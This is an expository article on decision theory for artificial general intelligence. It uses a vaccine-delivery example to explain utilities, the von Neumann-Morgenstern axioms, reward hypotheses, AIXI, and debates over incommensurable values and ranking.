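# How an artificial general intelligence could weigh unlike benefits and risks: common values, models and rules of thumb

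## The choice problem and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between options when it cannot be sure what each will lead to. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a piece of software. The standard advice, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where "value" means value as the agent judges it. Following this advice requires numbers, but most things people care about are not already expressed as numbers.

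The difficulty grows with the range of the agent's work. A chess program has one goal, winning, and the rules of chess determine which moves it can make. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the range of mental work people do, would have to weigh speed against money and money against safety, often in situations its designers never imagined. To compare such options by calculation, it must reduce unlike benefits to one value, risks to probabilities, and its circumstances to a description small enough to work with. The problem as a whole has no settled name. The closest term is "abstraction", used here to mean leaving out detail rather than the pattern-finding that puzzle benchmarks test.

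### Two routes to a clinic

Suppose an AI agent has to send a load of vaccines to a clinic by one of two routes. Route A is faster and cheaper, and Route B is safer. The agent can give each route a single score by subtracting one point for every hour on the road, one point for every $100 spent, and w points for a lost load, multiplied by the probability of losing it.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
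| Travel time | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost | $100 | $300 |
| Chance of losing the load | 2% | 0.1% |
| Score | −3 − 0.02w | −8 − 0.001w |

Route B is 5 points worse on time and money, but its extra safety is worth 0.019w. Route A is therefore better only if w is below about 263 (5 divided by 0.019). At the example's rates of exchange, a w of 263 means that losing the load is as bad as spending $26,300 or being delayed by eleven days. An agent that values the vaccines at their purchase price, say $10,000, has a w of 100 and chooses A. An agent that also counts the children who will go without a dose may well set w in the thousands, in which case it chooses B.

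With w fixed at 200, A scores −7 and B scores −8.2, so A is slightly better. If the chance of losing the load on A is actually 3%, A's score drops to −9 and B is the better choice. The two scores are equal when that chance is 2.6%.

The decision depends on two numbers: w, the hours of delay that a lost load is worth, and the 2% chance of loss. The value of w depends on what the agent, or whoever it works for, cares about, so no record of past deliveries, however long, can establish it. The 2% is a claim about roads, drivers and refrigerated boxes, and more evidence could correct it. An observer who only sees the agent take Route B cannot tell whether it cares more about the vaccines or trusts the road less, because a w of 300 with a 2% chance of loss gives A the same −9 as a w of 200 with a 3% chance.

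### Unlike benefits and one value

A utility is a number given to an outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With w at 200, Route A has a 0.98 chance of a safe arrival (utility −3) and a 0.02 chance of a loss (utility −203). The products are −2.94 and −4.06, which add up to the −7 above.

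The scores must show how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. Whether w is 200 or 300, the agent ranks the four possible outcomes the same way: safe arrival by A, safe arrival by B, loss on A, loss on B. Yet it chooses A when w is 200 and B when w is 300. Frank Ramsey in 1926, then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring these distances from choices between gambles. In the vaccine case, one would raise the chance of loss on A until the agent was indifferent between the routes. If that happens at 2.6%, its w is 200; if it happens at 1.1%, its w is 500. The method works for agents whose preferences obey a few axioms. The resulting scale, much like temperature, has no natural zero or unit, so doubling every score doesn't change the choice.

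Of the axioms, completeness matters most for unlike goods. It requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This looks harmless when the options are investment portfolios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder pair: two more people in the world learn to read, or two more people live to sixty. Must a rational agent prefer one of these, or count them as exactly equal?

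The answer depends partly on what "prefer" means. If a preference is just whatever the agent picks, completeness holds automatically, since the agent always ends up picking something. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, the agent may have no such judgement. Some philosophers hold that such options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. The delivery agent will still send its truck down one road or the other, but that doesn't show that it judged that road better.

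Engineers who build AI agents face the same difficulty under other names. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, the agent receives a scalar reward, a single number at each step, and is trained to maximise the total. Someone has to decide what goes into that number. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, takes the reward as given for simplicity but notes that designing it is an engineering problem in its own right, since a robot's reward may have to cover task success, time, energy and safety. Engineers usually combine such scores by a weighted sum, as the delivery agent does with hours, dollars and lost loads, and call this scalarisation. Decision analysts have a framework for it, associated with Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, which builds an overall ranking of options from a separate ranking on each dimension of value.

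### Risks, probabilities and world models

The 2% might come from a logbook that shows 4 lost loads in 200 trips. That frequency describes past trips, but the agent needs a probability for today's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who consults weather statistics before a dangerous ascent and must still ask whether she trusts the people who collected them and whether they apply to that day. Decision theorists speak of choice under risk when the probabilities are given, as in a lottery, and of choice under uncertainty when the agent must supply them. Most ordinary choices are made under uncertainty. Expected utility theory handles them by treating a probability as a degree of belief, so "2%" measures how strongly the agent expects a loss.

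An agent that has both numbers still needs a rule for combining them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory has three components: a utility function, a probability function, and a norm that an option is worth its expected utility. The norm is easy to overlook because it looks like arithmetic, but an agent can reject it. The agent could accept a w of 200 and a 2% chance of loss and still take Route B, because it thinks a small chance of something terrible should count for more than it does in a probability-weighted average.

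An agent can also get its probabilities from a world model, an internal representation that predicts what will follow from each action in each state. Zhu calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers have applied it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict their own actions along with what they will observe. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It defines a world model as a set of estimates of the probability that an action leads from one state of the environment to another, for every action and every pair of states. Each estimate must be within a fixed margin of the true probability.

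For the delivery agent, the state might be "loaded truck at the depot, road dry", the action "take Route A" and the next state "load spoiled". If the true probability is 2% and the agent's estimate is 3%, the model is off by one percentage point. Whether that matters depends on w. At a w of 200, the error changes the choice. At a w of 50, the agent should stay with Route A until the chance of loss passes 10.1%, so a one-point error makes no difference. An agent therefore cannot decide how accurate its model needs to be without some idea of what is at stake, which is one reason the two questions, though different in kind, are hard to answer separately.

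### Circumstances and what to leave out

An agent must describe its situation before it can assign either number. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, divides a decision problem into states, outcomes and acts. States are the features of the world that the agent does not control, outcomes are the good or bad events that matter to it, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. The scheme works only if the description of each outcome includes everything that affects its value. In the encyclopedia's example, lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome should be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade".

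Likewise, a lost load is a nuisance if the clinic has a month's stock in the fridge, but a disaster during a measles outbreak. An agent that records both as "load lost" has to give them the same w, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

Adding detail, though, quickly increases the number of possible states. Ten yes-or-no facts about the road, the truck and the clinic make 1,024 states, and twenty make more than a million. *Tradeoffs in complexity, abstraction, and generality* (2022), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, describes the general tradeoff: extra detail lets a model explain more but makes it harder to understand, while abstraction makes reasoning easier by filtering out detail but has a drawback of its own.

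This problem is especially acute for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent often cannot observe the state of the world directly and must rely on its history of observations and actions, and there are infinitely many possible histories. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for compressing them into a small, finite set of abstract states that still supports near-optimal choices. For the delivery agent, one such state might be "road doubtful, clinic short of stock".

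Two hypotheses differ on whether bigger computers would reduce the need for crude descriptions. According to the Big World Hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024, the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes their core argument: extra computing power does not close the gap, because the world grows more complex along with the machines. The same work describes a rival view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the more tasks a large model has to solve, the fewer solutions fit them all, so training may converge on whatever process generates reality. The need for crude descriptions should shrink as models grow if this second hypothesis is right, but will remain if Javed and Sutton are right.

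An environment is open-ended when nobody can list all its possible states, actions and outcomes in advance. Savage used two proverbs to draw a closely related distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. He insisted that his theory was valid only in small worlds, and *Making decisions in large worlds* starts from this restriction.

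The vaccine table is a small world, with two routes and two possible outcomes for each, but an actual delivery has more possibilities. A neighbouring clinic may offer its spare stock, or the truck may arrive on time at a clinic whose fridge broke down overnight. The 2% covers the broken fridge only if somebody thought of it. Decision theorists use the term unawareness for not having thought of a possibility, and they distinguish agents who suspect that their list is incomplete from agents who don't. Only an agent that suspects this can allow for it, for instance by reserving some probability for outcomes it has not thought of.

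An AGI can also choose without calculating. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing that uses only part of the available information. One example is "Never take a route that lost a load this month," which depends on a single fact and uses neither w nor the 2%.

### Five views

Two of the main views differ on w. One is that a single number is enough, because an agent with coherent choices acts as if it had a utility for every outcome, including lost loads. The other is that some values cannot be put on one scale, so no w is right for certain pairs of options.

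The remaining views mostly concern the 2%, and a person can combine them with either answer about w. Some writers hold that uncertainty is hard to reduce to a single number, because the evidence often doesn't determine one probability and the list of outcomes is seldom complete. Defenders of rules of thumb hold that under such conditions a good heuristic can match or beat a calculation based on guessed inputs. Richens and colleagues hold that any agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model, whether or not its designers built one in.

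## The case that one number is enough

The best argument for a single value derives it from an agent's preferences, which must satisfy four axioms. The argument does not assume that hours of delay and lost vaccines have anything in common. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the proof in the 1940s, and reinforcement learning researchers have since extended it to agents that act over many steps.

### Four axioms and a theorem

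The axioms are about lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, so Route A is a lottery with a 98% chance of a safe two-hour delivery and a 2% chance of a loss. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the axioms in roughly this form:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
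- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a chance of L to the same chance of M, provided the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery N in both cases.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

Independence is the least obvious of these axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it with a coin toss. The agent chooses between L and M after the coin has been tossed but before seeing the result. If the coin landed heads, the agent gets N regardless, and if it landed tails, the agent gets the one it chose. The choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so the agent should choose whichever of L and M it prefers. However, early critics doubted the axiom, and Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg later described choices in which many people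 depart from expected utility theory.

Continuity rules out absolute priorities. An owner violates it by refusing any extra chance of losing a load, however tiny, no matter how much time or money they would save. Such an owner would have to take a month-long detour to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

The proof builds the utilities step by step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work through it with four outcomes, the same number as in the vaccine case. The best outcome, a safe arrival by Route A, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, a loss on Route B, gets 0. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the owner is indifferent between a certain safe arrival by B and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the utility of a safe arrival by B. For an owner whose w is 200, it is 0.976, and the utility of a loss on A, found the same way, is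 0.024.

Independence then lets the agent replace each outcome in a lottery with the gamble it finds equally good. Route A becomes a gamble with a 98.05% chance of the best outcome, and Route B becomes one with a 97.46% chance. Both otherwise yield the worst outcome, so the agent only has to choose the route with the better chance of the best outcome. These percentages are the routes' expected utilities, and they are the earlier scores of −7 and −8.2 converted to a different scale.

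Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries in the order the agent prefers. Anyone who denies that an agent's preferences fit on one scale therefore has to reject at least one axiom.

The utilities describe preferences without explaining them. Naudé (2023) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that agents who meet the conditions behave "as if" they were maximising expected utility. A dispatcher who goes by gut feeling has a w of 200 if her choices between lotteries fit that value, even if she has never felt or calculated it. The theorem requires only a pattern of preferences between gambles, which answers the common complaint that literacy and long life share no measurable ingredient.

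### Limits instead of weights

An owner who would rather not choose a value for w might instead tell the agent to keep the chance of loss at or below 1% and, within that limit, take the fastest and cheapest route. Engineers often design agents this way, and Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity.

In the vaccine case, for example, the owner's 1% limit leads to a preference for Route B, with its 0.1% chance of loss, over Route A, with its 2%. Now suppose there is an even chance that a doctor will fly to the clinic anyway, in which case he can carry the vaccines at no risk. The plan "send them with the doctor if he flies, otherwise by Route A" has a 1% chance of loss, which is within the limit. It is also faster and cheaper than the same plan with Route B, so the rule now favours Route A. But if the doctor stays at home, the choice is between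 the same two roads as before, and an agent that applies the rule afresh will switch back to Route B.

A fixed w never produces this reversal, because the agent compares the two routes the same way whether or not a doctor might have flown. The owner can keep the limit, but then she has to explain why a flight that didn't happen should affect which road the truck takes.

### Finding the weights

The theorem guarantees that every outcome has a utility, but finding each utility individually is impractical when there are many outcomes. Ten attributes with five levels each make almost ten million outcomes. Keeney and Raiffa's framework, multi-attribute utility theory, scores each attribute separately instead. The overall value is typically the sum of those scores, as Morton notes in *Multiattribute value elicitation*.

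The sum needs weights, and the owner of the delivery agent may have no idea what her w is. She can more easily say how much she would pay, for one trip, for a better cold box that cuts the chance of losing the load on Route A from 2% to 1%. Suppose she would readily pay $50 but would refuse to pay $500. An analyst can keep narrowing that range until she no longer cares either way, say at $200. Since $200 is worth 2 points and the box removes 1% of w, w is 200. Her answer implies that losing a load is as bad as spending $20,000, though she never has to make that judgment directly.

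The analyst can check the first answer by asking a second question. An even better box that cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5% should be worth $300 to an owner whose w is 200. If she offers only $220, no single w fits both answers, and the analyst has to ask her which one she wants to revise.

Adding up the scores is valid only under certain conditions. When there is no risk, the attributes must be mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-off between some of them does not depend on the levels of the others. If the owner would pay $100 to save an hour on a trip that delivers the vaccines, she must be willing to pay the same on a trip that loses them. Dyer and Smith (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, take this condition from Keeney and Raiffa and agree that it is enough for an additive value function.

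Using a weighted sum to rank lotteries requires a stronger condition, additive independence. The course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* present it as a choice between two even gambles. In the vaccine case, the first gamble is between a two-hour trip with a safe load and a five-hour trip with a lost one. The second is between a five-hour trip with a safe load and a two-hour trip with a lost one. Both gambles carry the same chance of each travel time and of losing the load, and they differ only in how the times and losses are paired. A weighted sum gives both the same score, so it fits only an owner who is indifferent between them.

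Many owners would not be indifferent. Someone who cares about speed only if the vaccines arrive would choose the first gamble, because its slow trip is the one that loses the vaccines, so the delay wastes nobody's time. The weighted sum is wrong for her, but she still has a single number for each outcome. To calculate it, the agent counts hours only on trips that end in a safe arrival. With w at 200, this raises Route A's score from −7 to −6.96.

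Decision analysts have more general formulas for such cases. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives several from a weaker condition, utility independence. This condition holds when an agent's preferences between lotteries on one attribute do not depend on the level of another. The weighted sum is a special case of these formulas, so a single value may still work where a weighted sum fails.

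### From utilities to rewards

An agent that works for years makes a long series of choices, which together produce a whole history of events. Reinforcement learning handles this with a scalar reward, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed in 2004 that nothing more is needed. His reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among three assumptions that have shaped the field.

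Bowling and colleagues asked which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. The four axioms already give each history a utility. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, and the hypothesis would be trivially true. But this reward can depend on everything that happened earlier, so computing it may require a complete memory. A Markov reward, the kind most learning algorithms use, depends only on the latest observation and action.

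Their main theorem is that a Markov reward captures a preference relation exactly when the relation satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, temporal gamma-indifference. Gamma is a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to a particular kind of step. The axiom requires that adding a step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by the gamma of that step. Utilities then have a simple form:

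utility of (step, then history) = reward for the step + gamma × utility of the history

A two-step delivery illustrates this. In the first step the truck may have to wait an hour at a checkpoint, and in the second the driver opens the box and finds the load safe or lost. Suppose a safe load is worth 0, a lost one −200 and the wait −1, and the load has an even chance of surviving. If gamma is 1, the agent must be indifferent between waiting only if the load turns out safe and waiting only if it turns out lost. Either way, the chance of a wait is one half and the expected utility is −100.5. This is additive independence again, applied to steps instead of attributes.

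The owner who cares about delay only when the vaccines arrive is not indifferent. She values a wait followed by a loss at −200 rather than −201. A gamma below 1 can represent this preference. A safe load is 200 points better than a lost one without the wait and 199 points better after it, so the wait's gamma is 199/200, or 0.995. Its reward is −1. The formula then gives −1 for a wait followed by a safe load and −200 for a wait followed by a loss, as she wants.

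Other steps make later outcomes matter more. Suppose the first step is a radio message about a measles outbreak at the clinic, and it makes a loss three times as bad. Gamma would have to be 3, which the fifth axiom does not allow. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh cover this case. They assume only that preferences are memoryless, so an agent comparing possible futures from its present state can ignore how it got there. They prove that such preferences require two numbers for each step: a reward, and a positive multiplier on the value of everything that follows. A plain sum of rewards is enough only under a stronger axiom, additivity, which makes every multiplier equal to 1. Additivity also lets an agent plan each part of a task separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed.

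| First step | Gap in value between a safe and a lost load afterwards | What captures the preference |
|---|---|---|
| An hour's wait that costs the same either way | Stays at 200 | A plain sum of rewards |
| An hour's wait that matters only if the load arrives | Shrinks to 199 | Rewards with a gamma of 0.995 |
| News of a measles outbreak | Grows to 600 | A reward and a multiplier of 3 |

Some preferences cannot be represented even with the multiplier. An owner who wants two clinics served in turn prefers South after North and North after South. Changing the first step reverses her ranking of the options for the second, and multiplying by a positive number never reverses a ranking. Bowling and colleagues find the same problem in a form of risk aversion. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 for itself, and is penalized heavily for the variance of its total. It does best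 by choosing the opposite of whatever it received, so it has to remember the first step.

The usual remedy is to include more of the past in the agent's state, its description of the present. If the state records which clinic the agent served last, "South after North" and "South after South" become different events and can have different rewards. The state can also record the outbreak. This keeps the single number but requires more states, and their count already grows quickly with each new fact. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

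Bowling and colleagues call the hypothesis neither true nor false. They consider an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and they grant that a reward with several dimensions can express goals that a scalar Markov reward cannot. But any such goal violates at least one of the five axioms, so a critic of the single number can be asked which one the taxi should violate. Some axioms are harder to give up than others. Rejecting completeness means denying that the taxi must be able to rank every pair of options, while a critic who rejects only the fifth axiom can still accept one utility for each whole journey.

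The theorem also applies when the preferences belong to a designer and the agent only receives the numbers. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs the reward when the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms. The algorithm sorts the possible steps by preference and finds break-even gambles by repeated halving, much as the analyst did with the cold box.

### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that every ability we associate with intelligence can be explained by how it helps an agent collect reward. This is a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis because it is about which abilities an agent will develop while pursuing any one goal, not just whether rewards can express every goal.

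Silver and colleagues argue that the world is complicated enough for almost any simple reward to demand a wide range of abilities. One of their examples is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. It needs perception, planning, memory and social intelligence to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would likewise need language to predict messes from conversation and social skill to persuade small children to make fewer of them. Silver and colleagues extend the argument to general intelligence, which they think could arise from a single reward such as battery life or survival if the agent's experience is rich enough.

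Their best evidence comes from the game of Go. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero, a program that learned by trial and error, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned to play all the parts of the game together, including how to balance territory against influence. Territory is ground a player already controls, and influence is strength that may help later. The program learned this balance without being told how much influence a point of territory was worth.

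Much of an AGI's weighing would be of this kind. Once it has a top-level reward, it can in principle learn how much each lesser good contributes to that reward and trade them off on that basis. A delivery agent could learn how many loads a better cold box saves, but not how many dollars a saved load is worth unless its reward already covered both. This problem doesn't arise in Go because the rules define winning.

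Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how quickly such agents would learn, and they describe their examples, which also include Atari games and robotic gripping, as far narrower than the environments that animals face. They also suggest that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. If so, an agent's competence is poor evidence that its reward was the right one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, shifting the question from intelligence to whether an agent does what people want.

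### AIXI, the limiting case

In 2000, Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI receives an observation and a reward at each step. It treats every computer program that could have produced its experience so far as a hypothesis about how the world works. Each program is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program one bit shorter than another gets twice the weight. For each available action, AIXI calculates the total reward that each program predicts up to the end of the agent's life, assuming the agent keeps choosing in the same way. It then takes the action with the highest weighted sum.

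AIXI is thus expected utility theory with one reward and every computable world model. Hutter regards it as a general account of intelligence, and Naudé quotes his view that all tasks requiring intelligence can be expressed as "a maximization of some expected utility". No one can build AIXI, because no computer could do the calculation, even with unlimited time. Researchers have built approximations, one of which learned simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

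Even as an ideal, AIXI has faults. It assumes that the world is computable and that the agent is not part of it, so the agent cannot foresee being damaged or modified. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but he and Jan Leike later showed that the same is true of any way of choosing actions, which makes the result much less impressive.

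In the vaccine case, AIXI would calculate the 2% from its whole history and every hypothesis that fits it. It would not calculate w, so the reward would already have to reflect how much a lost load matters relative to an hour's delay. AIXI would try to maximize the reward it received, regardless of what happened to the patients.

### What an agent reveals by acting

Another argument for one number is practical and needs no axioms. The delivery agent has to send the truck down one road or the other, and its choice puts a bound on w. If it takes Route A when the chance of loss is 2%, its w is below about 263. If it takes Route B the next day, when the chance of loss on A has risen to 3%, its w is above about 172. Economists have long worked this way. Naudé notes that they can infer an agent's preferences from its choices without knowing them directly, an idea he traces to Ramsey and Paul Samuelson.

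On this view, if a designer declines to put a value on lost loads, the agent will still trade safety against time and money at some rate, but nobody will have examined that rate. Writing down a w of 200 at least lets the clinic object to it. This is a good reason to work out what rates an AI agent's choices imply, whether or not its designers used a weighted sum.

The rates need not agree with each other. Suppose that on the third day the chance of loss on A is 1.5% and the agent takes Route B. Its w would have to be above about 357, which contradicts the first day's choice. Each choice implies a range for w, but no single w explains all three. Exploitation arguments are meant to show that such an agent will suffer for its inconsistency, but that is a further claim, which doesn't follow from the fact that the agent acted.

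An observer could defend the single scale by pointing to some difference on the third day, such as an outbreak at the clinic. That may be the correct explanation, but if the observer can always add another detail, any behaviour would fit the claim that the agent maximises something. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the extreme case. For any fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, they define a reward of +1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it. An agent that follows the rule maximises that reward, even if the rule destroys every truck.

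The agent's choice of a road also doesn't show that it judged that road better. When a single w does fit the agent's choices, they show only the rate at which it trades lost loads against time and money. Its owner or the clinic's patients may not accept that rate.

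## The case that some values cannot be put on one scale

The theorem behind the single number applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms. Critics usually reject the completeness axiom, so they need an example of someone who reasons well and prefers neither of two options, but isn't indifferent between them. It is hard to tell this person from an indifferent one, because both may choose arbitrarily.

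### The small improvement test

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student of Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his elderly mother. Even if he had good estimates of how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, he might still find neither option better than the other.

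The small improvement test checks whether the student is indifferent between fighting and staying. Suppose the Free French offer him a slightly more useful posting. If the two options had been equal, the new posting would make fighting the better choice. But he would probably be as torn as before, which would mean the options were not equal to begin with.

With A for fighting, A+ for fighting in the better posting and B for staying, the argument runs:

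- Neither A nor B is better than the other.
- A+ is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.
- If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
- So A and B are not equally good.

The owner in the vaccine case can take the same test. If her w is about 263, she is indifferent between the two routes, and a $10 discount on Route A should make her prefer it. If the discount leaves her just as undecided, her w isn't 263, and it can't be any other number either, because any other w would have given her a preference before the discount.

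Goods that differ in kind do not always produce this result. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between them, so that a slightly better apple decides the matter, while another has no preference before or after the improvement. The fruit is the same, so the difference lies in the shoppers' preferences. A choice can also be hard when little depends on it, such as the choice between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that marrying the person you love is a big choice but not necessarily a hard one.

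### Parity or ignorance

Goodman defends an explanation by the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equal. Options on a par are in the same neighbourhood of value but have no exact rate of exchange. Unlike equality, parity does not always carry over from one comparison to the next. Apple pie with cream can be on a par with lemon sorbet, and the sorbet on a par with plain apple pie, even though the pie with cream is better than the plain one.

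Chang uses "incommensurable" only for options that have no common unit of measurement, and she doesn't think choices are hard because they lack one. There is no unit for the enjoyment of watching television or falling in love, but few people would struggle to choose between them.

The main rival explanation, epistemicism, is that one option is better but the chooser doesn't know which. Wang describes this as a minority position. Epistemicism can explain the result of the small improvement test. Someone who cannot tell which of two distant mountains is higher still cannot tell after a climber adds a stone to one of them, even though each mountain has an exact height.

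Chang replies with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to learn. A diner who has sampled both apple pie and lemon sorbet is choosing between them solely by how good each tastes to her. Neither tastes better, and whipped cream improves the pie without making it better than the sorbet. If she is the authority on what tastes good to her, ignorance cannot explain why she can't rank the two.

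That authority is open to doubt, because people can misjudge how much they enjoy things. A defender of the ignorance view may say that the diner has failed to notice a slight preference. The dessert case also doesn't settle Sartre's case. Wang finds it intuitive that the student's choice would stay hard even if he could predict every consequence. But the student might know all the consequences and still not know how much each one matters. Goodman gives the example of a donor who is unsure whether saving a child's life or protecting the oceans matters more.

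The two explanations have different implications for the single number. An owner who believes there is a correct w, and thinks 200 and 400 are equally likely, can use the average, 300, and send the truck by Route B. If there is no correct w, the average doesn't estimate anything. Chang thinks that in such cases a person can commit to one option, and that the commitment itself becomes a reason to choose it.

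### Covering values

In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, the psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) find the same difficulty in everyday decisions. They call two values, rather than two options, incommensurable if no higher scale, such as happiness or utility, measures both. They think people compare things using "covering values", each of which provides a common scale only in a particular context.

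In Walasek and Brown's main example, a university is choosing between two candidates for a post. The first has an h-index of 62, meaning that 62 of the candidate's papers have at least 62 citations each, and an average teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If the university cares about both research and teaching, it needs to know whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching. Walasek and Brown hold that this question has no answer, because there is no overall scale of "academic quality".

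Trade-offs are still possible within one covering value, such as teaching quality. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in extraversion improves a lecturer's teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and the same rise in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. Extraversion then counts 1.75 times as much as conscientiousness for teaching, but conscientiousness may count for more in research. If so, a model with only one set of weights would be wrong for teaching, research or both.

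Walasek and Brown cite experiments by Deparis and colleagues in which people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Some participants could answer "cannot compare" instead of stating a preference or saying they were indifferent. They gave that answer almost 20% of the time, in cases where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. Studies that don't offer this answer may therefore record people as indifferent when they aren't. The experiments don't show why people couldn't compare the apartments, and some participants may have been unsure what they wanted.

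Walasek and Brown conclude that when several covering values matter at once, only ranks are useful. A university can say which candidate is the better teacher, but knowing how much better doesn't help if amounts of teaching can't be weighed against amounts of research. It has to either compare the candidates on a single covering value or count how many covering values each candidate wins on.

This claim is stronger than Chang's and harder to defend. If the first candidate's h-index were 41 instead of 62, most universities would choose the second candidate, who is almost as good at research and much better at teaching. But a university that used only ranks would still place the first candidate ahead on research and the second ahead on teaching, just as before.

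The psychologist Jonathan Baron raised a similar objection with the case of a pregnant woman who has a dangerous brain infection. Treatment would raise her chance of a miscarriage by 0.00001, and she would accept it without hesitation, which suggests that she can trade one risk against the other. Walasek and Brown reply that she could make the same choice by following a fixed rule, without any trade-off. But under a rule that always puts the infection first, she would also accept treatment that made a miscarriage certain. A rule that ignores tiny risks avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which risks are tiny, and that decision sets a rough rate of exchange. Baron's case is therefore evidence against the claim that such values have no rate of exchange. It is still consistent with the view that the rate has limits but no exact value, so that an owner's w might lie between 200 and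 350.

### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Choosing by ranks has a price, which Walasek and Brown derive from a theorem about voting. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. He proved that no method meets all of these conditions:

- It works whatever the members' rankings are.
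- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the society.
- The society's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No single member always gets their way.

Arrow used only ranks because he assumed that nobody can measure one person's gain against another's loss. Walasek and Brown make the same assumption about covering values, so they can put attributes in the place of voters. They illustrate the result with three apartments:

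| Attribute | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |

Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size, Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent, and Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. A tenant who prefers whichever apartment is better on most attributes therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

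Adding up each apartment's ranks, with 1 for the best, avoids the circle, but removing a losing apartment can change which one comes first. In an example with seven attributes, Apartment 1 has a total of 13, Apartment 2 has 14 and Apartment 3 has 15, so Apartment 1 is the best. If Apartment 2 is no longer available and the tenant ranks the other two again, Apartment 3 has a total of 10 and Apartment 1 has 11, so Apartment 3 is now the best.

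Experiments often find reversals like this, and psychologists usually explain them as distortions in how people apply a single scale. Walasek and Brown think we should expect such reversals if there is no single scale. Arrow's theorem shows that someone who relies on ranks can make these inconsistent choices, but it doesn't show that ranks cause the reversals in experiments, because a person with a single scale whose weights shift with the context could make the same choices.

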